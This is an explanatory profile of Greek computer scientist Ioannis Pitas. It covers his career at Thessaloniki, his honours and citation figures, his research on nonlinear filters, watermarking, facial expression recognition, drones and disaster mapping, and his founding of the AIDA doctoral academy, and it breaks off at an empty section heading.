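# Ioannis Pitas: Career, Research and Public Views of a Greek AI Professor

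## Who is Ioannis Pitas, and what posts and honours has he held?

Ioannis Pitas (born 1957) is a Greek electrical engineer and computer scientist. He was professor of informatics at the Aristotle University of Thessaloniki from 1994 to 2025, and for most of that time he directed its Artificial Intelligence and Information Analysis (AIIA) laboratory. Engineers know him mainly for his older work on nonlinear filters (which clean or change an image by some rule other than a weighted sum of its pixels), digital watermarks (hidden marks that let an owner identify a media file) and biometrics (recognising people by bodily traits such as the face). He later worked on drones and the mapping of natural disasters. He also chairs the International AI Doctoral Academy (AIDA), a network through which European universities, institutes and companies share doctoral courses in AI.

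### Career at Thessaloniki

Pitas earned both his degrees at Aristotle University of Thessaloniki and rose from scientific assistant to full professor there. His department's profile page, *Pitas Ioannis*, dates his diploma in electrical engineering to 1980 and his doctorate to 1985. He joined the electrical engineering department as a scientific assistant in 1981 and became lecturer in 1986, assistant professor in 1989 and associate professor in 1994. That same year he changed departments to become full professor of informatics. A reference entry, *Pitas, I(oannis) 1957-*, gives 1988 for the assistant professorship and 1993 for the full professorship. Universities often elect someone to a post well before the appointment takes effect, which may explain the difference.

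He worked abroad mostly before he took the chair. Between 1983 and 1994 he was a visiting research associate at the University of Toronto, at Erlangen-Nuremberg in Germany, at Tampere in Finland and at the federal polytechnic in Lausanne, and he also taught at Toronto as a visiting assistant professor. His time at Toronto led to his first book, a 1990 monograph on nonlinear filters written with A. N. Venetsanopoulos, who worked there. A Greek CV on Aristotle University of Thessaloniki's site, *Σύντομο Βιογραφικό Σημείωμα του κ. Ιωάννη Πήτα*, gives a total of 12 foreign universities where he has been a visiting professor.

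### What he does now

Pitas is no longer a professor at the university, although the department's page still lists him as one from "1994 – today". A biography for a university forum, Aristotle Forum's *Ioannis Pitas*, gives 2025 as the end of his professorship and calls him a senior researcher at the university and at CERTH/ITI, the Information Technologies Institute of a public research centre in Thessaloniki. In an April 2026 email to the rectors of Greek universities, Pitas (2026), in *Δελτίο Τύπου για την διάλεξη Δρ. Ι. Πήτα*, signed as "principal researcher" at the same two places. The byline of an article he wrote for the Greek Mathematical Society, Pitas (2025), in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, also lists both affiliations and uses "Dr" instead of his earlier "Professor". This looks like ordinary retirement, since he turned 67 in December 2024 and Greek professors leave their chairs at that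 age.

According to the Greek CV, he gave up the AIIA lab a little earlier, in February 2025. His recent biographies do not name a successor.

He is still president of AIDA, according to the April 2026 signature. He was also still coordinating TEMA, an EU project on mapping and predicting natural disasters, in February 2026, when Koroni (2026) circulated his CV with a lecture notice, *Live free 'AIDA AI Excellence e-Lecture' by Dr. Ioannis Pitas (AUTH, CERTH)*. The project's entry in a European project catalogue, AIoDP's *Trusted Extremely Precise Mapping and Prediction for Emergency Management*, lists its dates as 1 December 2022 to 30 November 2026, so the planned term of that job has ended.

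### The AIIA lab

Pitas ran the AIIA Lab from 1999, but the group around him is older. The lab hosted an IEEE workshop on nonlinear signal and image processing in 1995, and it claims more than three decades of work in an undated description of itself.

*AIIA.CVML research group* (Pitas, 2024), a set of slides that Pitas prepared near the end of his directorship, gives the best picture of the lab's size. In November 2024 the lab had five faculty members, one postdoctoral researcher and more than 20 other researchers, presumably doctoral students and project staff. The slides group the lab's subjects under computer vision, machine learning, multimedia and social media, and computer graphics, and present autonomous systems such as drones as a field that combines several of these.

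Funding explains much of this, because the lab depends on research grants that it has to win in open competition, mostly from the European Union. A consortium of universities and companies answers a call, outside experts score the proposals, and the European Commission invites the winners to negotiate a contract. The Commission addressed its invitation for TEMA, the *GAP invitation letter*, to Pitas by name. According to the budget in the Commission's *Evaluation Summary Report*, the Aristotle University, as coordinator, asked for €1,381,875, or roughly €345,000 a year over 48 months. This was slightly less than the German Aerospace Center, a partner, asked for, and about 12% of the total EU contribution, which was €11.34 million according to UCP Knowledge Network's *TEMA*.

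TEMA is one of many. The lab's 2024 slides put the total at 75 projects, European and national. Pitas's CVs say that he took part in more than 75 and was principal investigator, the person answerable for the work, in 47. The lab's total and his own are practically the same number, so it can hardly have run a project without him. (The lab's older description gives 71 projects and 43 as principal investigator in its opening paragraph, then 75 and 47 in the biography further down. Whoever updated the one probably forgot the other.)

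### Fellowships, titles and prizes

Two of his honours are permanent grades in professional societies, and the societies' own pages confirm both.

The first came from the IEEE, the international engineers' institute, which made him a Fellow as of 1 January 2007. The IEEE Communications Society's *IEEE Fellows Elevated as of 1 January 2007* cites his "contributions to nonlinear signal and image processing, digital watermarking and biometrics". According to the IEEE Signal Processing Society (2012), the IEEE's board may make at most 0.1% of the members Fellows each year.

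The European Association for Signal Processing (EURASIP) made Pitas a Fellow in 2013. EURASIP started its fellowship in 2007, describes it as its most prestigious honour, and usually elects three or four people a year. He was one of four in 2013 and among the first 27 overall. Like the IEEE citation, his EURASIP citation mentions watermarking and nonlinear processing, but it lists "human-centered computing" instead of biometrics. Neither citation mentions machine learning or drones. Both fellowships recognise work he did before the deep-learning era, so they are not prizes for AI in today's sense.

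Pitas's biographies usually list "IEEE Distinguished Lecturer" beside his two fellowships, but it is a temporary speaking appointment. Several of the IEEE's member societies appoint lecturers for a fixed term and help pay for them to speak to local chapters. The IEEE Signal Processing Society's *SPS Announces 2025 Class of Distinguished Lecturers and Distinguished Industry Speakers* (2025) describes a two-year term. Pitas was already using the title in 2021. The same society's *Past Lecturers*, which covers 1986 to 2024, does not include him, although the society is the one closest to his work. Some other part of the IEEE must have appointed him, but his biographies do not say which one or when.

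Most of his prizes are Greek. Aristotle University of Thessaloniki (2009) reported that it gave him an award in November 2009 as its most-cited author over the previous five years, with more than 8,500 citations. The Bodossaki Foundation, a Greek charity that supports science and education, honoured him for his scientific contribution, but the university's announcement, *Award from the Bodossaki Foundation*, does not date the prize. In January 2011 he joined the awards board of the IEEE Signal Processing Society, according to the university's *Professor Ioannis Pitas became a member of the awards board* (2011).

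### Conferences, journals and the IEEE initiative

His most visible service was as general chair of ICIP 2001, which the AIIA lab brought to Thessaloniki. ICIP is the IEEE's yearly conference on image processing and the largest in the field. In 1998 he was technical chair of EUSIPCO, the European signal processing conference, responsible for choosing the papers.

Pitas's 2026 CV claims that he has given 171 invited talks, co-organised 38 conferences and served on the technical committees of 291. His record for 2006 makes the last figure more plausible. The IEEE CAS Society's *Annual Report 2007* (2007), which records the activities of a committee on digital signal processing, lists him on the programme committees of 11 meetings between May and December of that year. Four were in November, in Nevada, Seoul, Cancún and Sydney. Members of such committees mainly review submissions and are not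 expected to attend every meeting. In December 2006 he was also due to give a plenary lecture at a symposium in Yonago, Japan.

According to biographies from around 2021, Pitas had been associate editor or co-editor of nine international journals. By February 2026, the reported number was 23. He may have taken on some new editorships, but an increase of 14 in about five years more likely reflects a broader definition, perhaps one that includes guest-edited special issues.

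He also founded and chaired the IEEE Autonomous Systems Initiative, which brought the institute's signal processing specialists into work on self-driving cars and drones. He was its chair in 2021, and the 2026 biographies describe him as a former chair.

### How many papers, and what the rankings measure

Pitas has published a very large number of papers, though his biographies give different totals. The earliest biography below is a conference biography from IEEE (2021).

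| Biography | Papers | Citations | h-index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IEEE, 2021 | 1,090+ | 30,000+ | 80+ |
| AIIA Lab, late 2022 or after | 920+ | 35,200+ | 88+ |
| Aristotle University of Thessaloniki, 2025 | 970+ | 38,300+ | 92 |
| Koroni, February 2026 | 980+ | 39,400+ | 94 |

Citations rise steadily through the table, but the paper count drops by 170 before rising again. A cumulative count of published papers shouldn't fall, so somebody must have changed the counting rule or cleaned up the list. The number of books to which he had contributed chapters also fell over the same interval, from 50 to 47, which supports this explanation. None of the biographies defines a "paper". The lab's separate total, more than 1,300 in 2024, includes work by colleagues.

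Outside databases give lower counts. The author profile *Ioannis Pitas*, compiled automatically from computer science publications, lists at least 689 papers from 1985 to 2026. Such databases tend to miss work in medical journals and in Greek, and Pitas has worked on medical and dental imaging. They can also overcount. This profile lists a road-segmentation method called SNE-RoadSegV2 both as a 2024 preprint and as a 2025 journal article, and it has a separate entry for a correction to a paper on potholes. The count of his journal articles in dblp, the standard bibliography of computer science, reached 250 in 2025, so most of his papers are from conferences, which is normal in computer vision. A fair estimate is between 700 and 1,000 papers in total.

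The Greek CV describes its 38,300 citations as being by other people. This needs correcting, because the number fits the series that his English biographies take from Google Scholar, which includes an author's citations of his own work.

An h-index of 94 means that 94 of his papers have at least 94 citations each. This takes at least 8,836 citations, less than a quarter of his total, and the index doesn't reflect how the rest are distributed. It favours steady output over a long career, and it never falls. It also gives every co-author full credit. One 2025 article on steering groups of flying robots by hand gestures has eight authors, and each can count it in full. This matters a lot for Pitas, who directed a lab of more than 20 researchers for a quarter of a century and whose name went on much of its work, and I don't think anyone could work out from the index how much of the thinking was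 his.

The same limits apply to the ranking his biographies quote most often, in which the website Research.com placed him first in Greece and 319th in the world in computer science. The site ranks scientists by a version of the h-index restricted to one discipline, so the rank is the same kind of evidence. It also dates from 2022, although biographies were still repeating it in 2026. Researchers are ranked nationally by where they work, so a Greek list would not include Georgios Giannakis, a Greek signal-processing researcher who was at the University of Minnesota and whom EURASIP made a Fellow five years before Pitas.

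## What did he contribute to image processing, computer vision and machine learning?

Individual papers show what Pitas did himself better than the totals do. He worked on filters from the mid-1980s, watermarks from the mid-1990s, faces mainly in the 2000s, and drones and disasters from about 2017. His own contribution is clearest in the work on filters and watermarks, where he published alone or with one colleague. On the later papers he is usually listed last, after younger researchers.

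### Nonlinear filters

A digital image is a grid of numbers that give the brightness of each pixel, and cameras and transmission lines introduce errors into it. The simplest repair is to replace each pixel with the average of a small window around it. This works well on faint noise spread over the whole image, because errors in opposite directions cancel, but it works badly on a few large errors, because it spreads them to neighboring pixels. For example, if a row of pixels has the values 12, 11, 200, 13, 12, and 200 is an error, a three-pixel average changes the middle three values to 74.3, 74.7 and 75. Averaging also blurs edges, because a window that straddles an edge mixes values from both sides.

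The median filter sorts the values in the window and takes the middle one. For 11, 200 and 13, it returns 13 and discards the erroneous 200.

The L-filter generalises the median filter. It also sorts the values in a window, but then takes a weighted sum y = Σ aᵢx₍ᵢ₎, where x₍₁₎ is the smallest value, x₍₂₎ the next, and so on. With three pixels, the weights 0, 1, 0 give the median and ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ give the ordinary average. An engineer can choose weights in between to suit the noise. This is useful because, on bell-shaped noise, the median of three pixels leaves about 35% more variance than their average.

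The nonlinear mean takes a different route. It transforms the values with a function g, averages them, and transforms the result back:

y = g⁻¹(Σ aᵢ g(xᵢ) / Σ aᵢ)

This is the ordinary average when g(x) = x, the geometric mean when g(x) = ln x, and the harmonic mean when g(x) = 1/x. The table compares the filters on the error above and on a clean edge, using a three-pixel window and repeating the end pixels.

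| Filter | Output for 11, 200, 13 | Output for the step 10, 10, 10, 50, 50, 50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average | 74.7 | 10, 10, 23.3, 36.7, 50, 50 |
| Median | 13 | 10, 10, 10, 50, 50, 50 |
| L-filter with weights ¼, ½, ¼ | 59.3 | 10, 10, 20, 40, 50, 50 |
| Harmonic mean | 17.4 | 10, 10, 13.6, 21.4, 50, 50 |

Only the median leaves the edge intact. The L-filter looks poor here because the example has only three pixels. With five, the weights 0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0 discard the highest and lowest values and average the rest. The harmonic mean nearly removes the bright error but fails badly on a dark one. It gives 2.9 for 100, 1, 100, so the user has to know which kind of error to expect. The median removes bright errors, but it also removes bright lines one pixel wide, because the two have the same pattern of pixel values.

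Pitas did not invent most of these filters. The statistician John Tukey popularised the running median in the 1970s, and Alan Bovik, Thomas Huang and David Munson proposed L-filters in 1983. The nonlinear mean filter is closer to his own, since he and Venetsanopoulos introduced it to image processing in 1986. Their 1990 book, *Nonlinear Digital Filters*, brought the different families of filters together at a time when, they noted, most books on filters dealt with linear ones. In the preface, they trace the idea for the book to Pitas's visit to Toronto in September 1988, by which time they had already written papers together on many of these filters. The record does not show which of them contributed what.

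### Watermarking

The watermarking papers address a practical problem of the 1990s. A digital copy of a picture is identical to the original, so a photographer who finds one on somebody else's site needs a way to prove where it came from. *A method for signature casting on digital images* (Pitas, 1996) is a four-page conference paper that Pitas wrote alone, using "casting" to mean putting the mark in. *Copyright protection of images using robust digital signatures* (Nikolaidis and Pitas, 1996) presented one such method, which slightly changes the brightness of randomly selected pixels and later compares their average with that of the unmarked pixels.

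In its simplest form the method works like this:

1. The owner picks a secret key, which drives a random-number generator that splits the pixels into two equal sets, A and B.
2. The owner adds a small number k to every pixel in A and publishes the image.
3. To test a suspect copy, the owner uses the key to recreate the two sets and subtracts the average of B from the average of A.

Two random halves of an ordinary image have nearly the same average, so the difference between them is close to zero without the mark and close to k with it. The owner needs only the key for the test, not the original image.

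Whether a difference is close enough to zero depends on its standard error, which is σ√(2/n) if the pixel values have standard deviation σ and each set has n pixels. A 256 by 256 image has 65,536 pixels, so n is 32,768. With σ = 50, the standard error is 0.39, and a mark of k = 2 produces a difference of about 5 standard errors. An unmarked image would show a difference that large about once in 6.5 million tests. Yet the mark changes brightness by only two levels out of 256, which is very hard to see. The method is weaker on small images because they have fewer pixels. At 128 by 128, the same mark produces a difference of only about 2.6 standard errors.

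The test works only if the detector can identify which pixels belong to A. Shifting the image by a single pixel, cropping it, rotating it or resizing it breaks the match, so the difference falls to about zero unless the owner can first undo the change. Blurring the image with a 3 by 3 average shrinks the expected difference from 2 to about 0.22, roughly half a standard error, because it spreads each marked pixel's extra brightness over its neighbours. Strong JPEG compression does similar damage because it discards fine variation between pixels first. Anyone who gets the key can remove the mark by subtracting k from the pixels in A.

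A cheater can also claim someone else's picture without removing the mark. If he tried several million keys on it, which a computer can do quickly, he would probably find one that passes the statistical test by luck. He could also add his own mark, and then both marks would pass. Passing the test is therefore good evidence of ownership only if the owner registered the key before the dispute.

In *Embedding Parametric Digital Signatures in Images*, Bors and Pitas put the watermark in the wave patterns that make up an image rather than directly in its pixels. They chose certain blocks of the image, rewrote each as a sum of these patterns (the discrete cosine transform), and adjusted the strengths of selected waves to satisfy a fixed rule. JPEG compression uses the same transform, so a watermark placed there is more likely to survive it. The detector still has to find the right blocks, though,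 and cropping or rotating the image can prevent that.

Researchers at MIT developed a closely related statistical method, Patchwork, at about the same time, so Pitas was one of several people who had the idea. Still, his personal contribution is easier to document here than in the rest of his work.

### Faces and expressions

*Facial expression recognition in image sequences using geometric deformation features* (Kotsia and Pitas, 2007) is one of Pitas's most widely cited papers. Irene Kotsia, its first author, was then a doctoral student in Thessaloniki. The data came from the Cohn-Kanade database, a collection of short films in which people perform expressions on request, going from a neutral face to the peak of the expression.

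In Kotsia and Pitas's first method, a person places some of the points of a standard wire-frame face, called Candide, on landmarks in the opening frame. Software then follows the wire frame through the video until the expression is strongest. Subtracting each point's first position from its last gives a list of movements, such as how far the corners of the mouth have travelled. A support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest gap between two classes, uses this list to classify the expression as anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness or surprise. Kotsia and Pitas extended the classifier to handle all six at once. Their second method first detects small facial movements, such as a raised brow, and infers the expression from the combination.

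The first method was right 99.7% of the time and the second 95.1%. Those figures are high partly because the task was easy. The films show posed expressions from the front in good light, and the methods had a neutral frame to measure from and a person to place the grid. Few of these conditions hold on a street or in a video call.

The grid's movement also does not capture wrinkles and bulges in the skin, so Kotsia, Zafeiriou and Pitas combined the grid with a second analysis in *Texture and shape information fusion for facial expression* (2008). This analysis breaks the face image into additive parts chosen to distinguish the expressions.

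Neural networks have since replaced this kind of system. They learn useful features directly from pixels, so nobody has to place a grid. Researchers also moved to large collections of web photographs, where accuracy on the usual seven or eight categories is often only between 60 and 70 percent. The premise that a face shows what someone feels is also disputed. In 2019 the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed the evidence and concluded that people scowl, smile or frown in too many different situations for a face alone to be a reliable sign of an emotion. A program can therefore label a posed scowl correctly and still be wrong about whether the person is angry.

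Pitas's group later worked on how to stop software from recognising a face. dblp lists papers on this from 2019 and 2020, including one on adversarial de-identification, which makes small changes to a photograph so that a neural network misidentifies the person. Like the watermarks, this technique depends on changes to pixels that people barely notice.

### Drones: MultiDrone and Aerial-Core

MultiDrone, an EU project that Pitas coordinated from 2017 to 2019, aimed to let a small crew film outdoor events such as bicycle races with several drones at once. A director would choose the shots, and the drones would do much of the flying and camera work themselves. This required defining each type of shot precisely enough for a machine to carry it out. Ioannis Mademlis, Pitas and four others did part of this work in a 2019 survey that formally classified drone shots. In 2020, Pitas and three colleagues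 published a study of the constraints that each type of shot places on following a moving target.

Much of the remaining work was on safety. A drone over a sports event must not come down on spectators, so the group trained networks to find crowds in aerial images and choose safe landing sites. These networks have to be small because a drone can carry only a modest computer.

The system as a whole was the work of many people. Its main description is a 2023 journal article with 17 authors from universities, companies and a broadcaster. Mademlis is listed first and Pitas last.

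The group had a narrower role in Aerial-Core, a project that developed flying robots to inspect and maintain power lines. The project's 2024 overview has 30 authors, led by Aníbal Ollero of Seville, with Pitas fourth. The Thessaloniki papers on the subject deal with vision: finding power-line components in drone images, a benchmark for such detectors, and synthetic images for training a network to trace the cables. Other papers deal with hand gestures, which would let a worker on a pylon direct a drone without a controller.

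### TEMA and the shortage of labels

TEMA applied similar methods to forest fires and floods. Militsis, Mygdalis and Pitas (2024) wrote in *Sensing and Big Data Analytics for Natural Disaster Management* that the project was to produce its maps and predictions in real time, using drones, smart sensors, satellite images, terrain data, and official weather data and forecasts.

The Thessaloniki group's main task was to interpret the images. *Wildfire Image Analysis* (Tzimas, Fotiou et al., 2024) distinguishes three levels of detail. A classifier decides whether an image contains fire, and a detector draws a box around the fire. Segmentation assigns every pixel to a class such as fire, smoke or burnt ground. Segmentation is the most useful to emergency services because the labelled pixels can be converted into an area on a map once the camera's position is known.

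But segmentation needs training images in which a person has labelled every pixel. The TEMA wildfire dataset has 2,236 images, pooled from an earlier collection called BLAZE and from sets made in Finland and Sardinia. For floods, the group had 548 labelled images, plus a Greek video of 567 frames and an Italian one of 1,204 for testing. These datasets are small by the standards of modern machine learning, and a fire in a new kind of landscape may look different from any in the images. In much of its recent work, the group tries to use fewer labels.

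### Two recent papers

In *Federated Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation*, Charalampakis, Mygdalis and Pitas (2025) tried to train a model without any labels when the images are held by several organisations that won't share them. SIMAR, an EU project on industrial inspection, funded the work, but it addresses the same problem.

Each organisation, or client, starts with a copy of DINO, a vision network already trained on a large image collection. DINO turns each location in an image into a list of 768 numbers, and similar objects get similar lists. The client keeps DINO unchanged and trains only a small add-on that compresses these lists to 70 numbers while keeping the lists for similar objects similar. The client also learns one typical list, or centroid, for each class, and assigns every pixel to the centroid it matches best. Each client then sends its add-on and centroids, but not its images,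 to a central server, which combines them across clients and sends the result back.

The centroids are hard to combine because the classes have no names. Centroid 3 may stand for road at one client and sky at another, so averaging the two would be meaningless. In FedCC, the proposed solution, the server ignores the numbering and puts all the centroids in one pool (486 for 18 clients and 27 classes). It can then group similar centroids and average each group (the k-means version), or start from a random centroid and keep adding the one farthest from those already chosen (the maximin version).

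Charalampakis and colleagues tested this on street scenes (Cityscapes), everyday photographs (CocoStuff) and industrial pipes, with 984 training images of pipes from three sites and a fourth site held back for testing. Each score below is the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area, averaged over the classes and given as a percentage. FedAvg is the standard method, which averages centroids by number. "Pooled" means one computer had all the images.

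| Test | FedAvg | FedAvg with FedCC | Pooled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Street scenes, 3 clients | 21.12 | 21.83 | 21.0 |
| Street scenes, 6 clients | 19.94 | 21.80 | 21.0 |
| Street scenes, 18 clients | 21.25 | 21.53 | 21.0 |
| Everyday photographs, 18 clients | 24.69 | 25.39 | 25.41 |
| Pipes, 3 clients | 84.10 | 84.87 | 85.66 |

Most of the benefit comes from cooperation itself. On the pipes, without the final clean-up step, clients training alone averaged 67.2 and the worst scored about 40, while the shared models scored between 78 and 83. FedCC adds less than two points in every case in the table.

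The evidence for that extra gain is weaker than Charalampakis and colleagues suggest. They call the improvement consistent, but adding FedCC to two other standard training methods sometimes lowered the score, from 84.63 to 83.52 on the pipes with one method and from 24.69 to 23.15 on the photographs with the other. Their significance tests give tiny p-values, some below 10⁻²⁵, but these mostly compare two trained models image by image. They show that one model beat the other on those images, but a new training run might give a different result. The team repeated the training with four more random starts only for the photographs, and there the t-test gave a much less extreme p-value of 0.015. It's also odd that on street scenes FedAvg with FedCC beat the pooled model at all three numbers of clients, although the pooled model should have an advantage. Random variation between training runs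 may affect the scores about as much as FedCC does.

An overlap of 22% is also far too low for driving. The pipe result is more practical, but that task only requires separating pipe from background. The method also requires the number of classes in advance. Although the images never leave the client, the experiments don't test whether someone could recover private information from what the client sends.

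The second paper, by Matthaios Tzimas, Vasileios Mygdalis, Christos Papaioannidis and Pitas, appeared in the journal *Pattern Recognition* in 2026. Its method uses a single labelled pixel as supervision for separating one kind of object from its background. A full-HD image has about two million pixels, so labelling only one saves a lot of work.

The idea has a precedent in *Realizing Pixel-Level Semantic Learning in Complex Driving Scenes* (2020), which used one labelled pixel per class on Cityscapes. That method learns what each class looks like from the labelled pixels, predicts labels for the rest, corrects the predictions using their position in the scene, trains a network on the result, and repeats the process. An early wrong prediction can therefore become training data for the next round. Demirel (2026) also trained a model with one randomly chosen labelled pixel for each foreground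 class. The Thessaloniki paper's two-class setting is simpler than a street scene with many classes, but it suits fires, floods and pipes.

Pitas is the last author of both papers, as the head of an engineering group usually is, and of most of his recent work. Between 2020 and 2026, dblp lists only two papers he wrote alone, a 2021 paper on privacy and regulation in autonomous systems and a 2022 paper on human posture, each one page long in conference proceedings. In these years he chose problems, won the grants and supervised. Mademlis, Mygdalis, Papaioannidis and the students they worked with probably did most of the detailed technical work.

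### Textbooks

His textbooks mostly cover methods from before neural networks dominated the field. *Digital Image Processing Algorithms* (1993) and its successor from Wiley, *Digital Image Processing Algorithms and Applications* (2000), cover transforms, filtering, compression, edge detection, segmentation and shape description. They include C code and suit students and engineers who need to implement a method more than readers who want proofs. *3D Image Processing Algorithms* (2000), written with Nikos Nikolaidis, his co-author on the watermarking paper, does the same for three-dimensional images such as medical scans.

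Other books on the AIIA Lab's list serve narrower groups. The 1990 monograph is for researchers and graduate students. Pitas also wrote Greek textbooks on image processing (1999) and on digital television and video (2010). These matter locally because Greek universities give students free textbooks and teach many undergraduate courses in Greek. He self-published an English book on video and television through Amazon in 2013, and a Chinese publisher released a volume on video processing in 2017. Some titles, such as *Graph-Based Social Media Analysis* (2015), are collections he edited, with chapters by many authors. His later four-volume *Artificial Intelligence Science and Society* is for a much wider public.

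## What has he done for AI education in Europe?

Since 2020 Pitas has put much of his teaching effort into AIDA, which he chairs. Doctoral students in AI usually work in one department, and few departments can teach the whole field. A student writing a thesis on speech recognition may need a reinforcement learning course that nobody nearby can teach but a professor in another country already does. AIDA's founders wanted universities to open such courses to each other's students.

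They also wanted to keep researchers in Europe. AI4Media, an EU-funded research network on AI for media and society, argued that European universities had great talent that needed nurturing. One of its formal objectives was to attract talented people and give them reasons to stay. Shared courses directly help fill gaps in teaching but can do much less about emigration, since people who leave probably do so mainly for pay, computing power or a better-known laboratory.

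### How AIDA works

AI4Media started the International AI Doctoral Academy (AIDA) together with VISION, the project that coordinated the EU's AI research networks. Three of those networks joined them: ELISE (machine learning), HumanE-AI Net (AI that supports human intelligence) and TAILOR (trustworthy AI). Pitas (2021), in *International AI Doctoral Academy (AIDA)*, dates the launch to 3 November 2021 and counts 67 members (50 universities and 17 research institutes and companies). Idiap Research Institute, a founding member, gives the same numbers in its announcement, *AIDA*.

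*IAIDA organisation and curriculum design* (Pitas, Koroni and colleagues, 2021) set out the plan in February 2021, before the launch. Every member signs a memorandum of understanding. Universities with doctoral studies in AI become full members if they are in the EU or a country associated with its research programme, and associate members if they are elsewhere. Institutes and companies have their own category. Only full members vote in the General Assembly, which elects a small management board and a coordinating university, initially Thessaloniki. The coordinator's representative is the chair.

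To take a course at another university, a student asks to join, the student's supervisor confirms the request, and the lecturer handles the paperwork at the teaching university. A semester course runs for 40 to 70 hours and carries 5 to 7 European study credits (ECTS), of which 60 make up a full-time year. A short course of 16 hours carries 1.5. But AIDA cannot oblige the teaching university to award these credits or the home university to accept them.

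AIDA does not award degrees. Students who collect enough credits get a certificate of attendance, which the memorandum describes as "NOT a degree". The 2021 plan offered certificates in AI core, AI and media, and AI and society, each requiring some credits from the chosen strand and some from the other two. It used placeholders for the numbers of credits, which the board was to set later.

This makes some of the official language misleading. The plan rated AI4Media's target of establishing a doctoral programme as 100% complete because the plan itself had been submitted. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 3*, the EU's public summary of AI4Media's last year, still calls AIDA "a PhD programme on AI", although it is closer to a shared course catalogue with an exchange scheme.

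### What it has delivered

AIDA's membership grew quickly and then levelled off. It had reached 73 by February 2022, according to AI4Media's *A successful launch of the International Doctoral Academy on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), and 80 by November 2024, when Pitas counted 60 universities and 20 research centres and companies. By then AIDA had 160 lecturers but only 243 registered students.

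Many more people took the courses than registered as AIDA students, because the courses are open to students and graduates of any discipline anywhere. In *Call for Fall 2025 / Winter 2026 AIDA course or seasonal school proposals*, Efi P (2025) of AIDA's office gave the latest totals as 55 short and 44 semester courses with more than 3,500 registrants, and 14 summer schools with 700. The courses averaged about 35 people each and the summer schools 50.

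Other counts are less consistent. In August 2024 AI4Media (2024) reported that more than 2,000 people had attended over 80 courses, but three months later Pitas's slides listed more than 3,300 participants for 82. The higher figure may count a person once for every course taken. If participants were counted the same way in the slides and the 2025 circular, the next 17 courses added only about 200, or 12 each, although both totals are rounded. Pitas's total of 10,000 registrations, in a 2025 article, also includes 70 single lectures. Subtracting the courses and summer schools leaves about 5,800 registrations for the lectures, so more than half of the total were probably for sessions of about an hour.

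AI4Media's junior fellows scheme sent doctoral students and young researchers to work at another institution. Physical visits lasted one to three months, and the scheme also accepted virtual exchanges. It arranged 88 exchanges involving 65 organisations, short of the 2021 target of more than 100. The pandemic disrupted travel early in the project.

Registrations do not show how many people finished a course, how much they learned or whether they stayed in Europe. A committee controls quality mainly through its initial review of the proposals. Lecturers need a doctorate but do not have to come from a member institution. Better evidence would be the share of credits that home universities accepted and where the exchange students later worked.

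### The lab's own courses

Pitas was the lecturer for three of the ten entries in AIDA's first programme, for spring 2021, on neural networks and computer vision. One was the AIIA lab's web lecture series on computer vision and machine learning, which had grown to 232 lectures by November 2024.

The lab's short courses cover a lot of ground quickly. Aristotle University of Thessaloniki advertised one, connected with AIDA's 2025 summer school, with a syllabus that runs from clustering and classification through the perceptron (the simplest artificial neuron) and deep networks to language models and image generators. This suits an engineer who needs an overview, but a doctoral student would have to follow it with something narrower.

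### Who pays for it

AIDA's founding memorandum imposes no financial obligations on members, who bear their own costs. In the first years, central funding came mainly from the EU projects. AI4Media ended in August 2024. According to its *Final Report on Dissemination and Communication activities* (2024), the project had maintained AIDA's website, and the plan was to seek funding, partnerships and other support afterwards. CORDIS nevertheless lists AIDA's sustainability as already ensured.

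Since then AIDA has tried to earn money from events. The main one in 2025 was a summer symposium and school in Thessaloniki from 14 to 18 July. AIDA's *AICET2025 Lecture/Special Session/Tutorial/Short Course Proposal Form* (2024) said the organisers wanted a "healthy surplus" to fund AIDA's future management, and asked prospective lecturers whether they could come without help with their expenses. AIDA's web page for the event, *Invited Lectures, Tutorials, Short Courses, Workshops*, confirms that any surplus from registration fees would go to AIDA. It also lists TEMA and SIMAR as technical sponsors, a term that usually means support in kind.

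Cook Medical, an American medical device maker, also provided some money. Pitas (2025) named it as the sponsor in his invitation to the opening evening and said it was looking for research partners in MRI-guided procedures. Neither the form nor the event page gives an amount, so the surplus may have been small. AIDA's project manager had email addresses at both the university and CERTH/ITI, which suggests that these two paid much of the office cost.

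AIDA stayed active after the EU project ended, with some of the work moving to Hungary. Efi P (2025), in *Join the new AIDA online short course*, announced a one-day class on deep learning taught from Debrecen that October. The University of Debrecen scheduled the next summer school there for 24 to 28 August 2026 (*AIDA AICET 2026*) and listed Pitas as a plenary speaker (*AIDA AICET2026 Call for Participation*). AIDA's founding memorandum runs from 2021 to 2026 unless the General Assembly extends it.

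### Is AI a discipline of its own?

Pitas thinks universities should go beyond sharing courses and treat AI as a separate science, which he calls AI Science and Engineering (AISE). In the lecture slides *AI Science and Engineering*, he defines it as the interdisciplinary study and engineering of artificial systems that "mimic and/or surpass human intelligence" in analysing information and in human interaction with the world. He puts at its core machine learning and symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as symbols and reasons about them with logical rules. He describes robotics, signal processing and data science as closely related fields, and psychology, philosophy and linguistics as complementary ones.

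Symbolic AI fits awkwardly in this scheme. None of the 12 core courses in AIDA's 2021 curriculum is about it, and Pitas writes elsewhere that it failed because the world is too complicated to describe well in logic. But in his slides, he says that the next breakthrough requires combining it with machine learning, so he seems to include it because of what he hopes the field will become.

An AISE degree would contain a lot of mathematics: calculus, optimisation, geometry, linear algebra, graph theory, probability and statistics, and logic. Pitas would add philosophy, ethics and training in language. He lists physics and biology with question marks, and asks whether he is prescribing "universal AI scientists".

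He also raises the main objection, that AI has traditionally belonged to computer science and may not have a scientific method of its own. He answers that a new discipline does not necessarily need one. Electrical and mechanical engineering grew out of physics as people specialised, and he thinks AI, data science and web science are now growing out of computer science in the same way. He would group these fields in schools of "Information Science and Engineering", with separate departments for computer science, mathematics, computer engineering, AI and the web.

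The analogy shows that a discipline can split off without a new method, but it doesn't show that AI should. Most of the mathematics on his list already belongs in a good statistics or computer science degree, so a university could add the missing courses without a new department. He counts 12 AI schools or departments and 59 undergraduate programmes worldwide, but he says that demand drives most of them. His best argument is that many computer science departments teach too little mathematics, and a new department could set its own requirements. He does not offer a comparison to show whether it would produce better graduates than a reformed existing department.

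### What schools should teach

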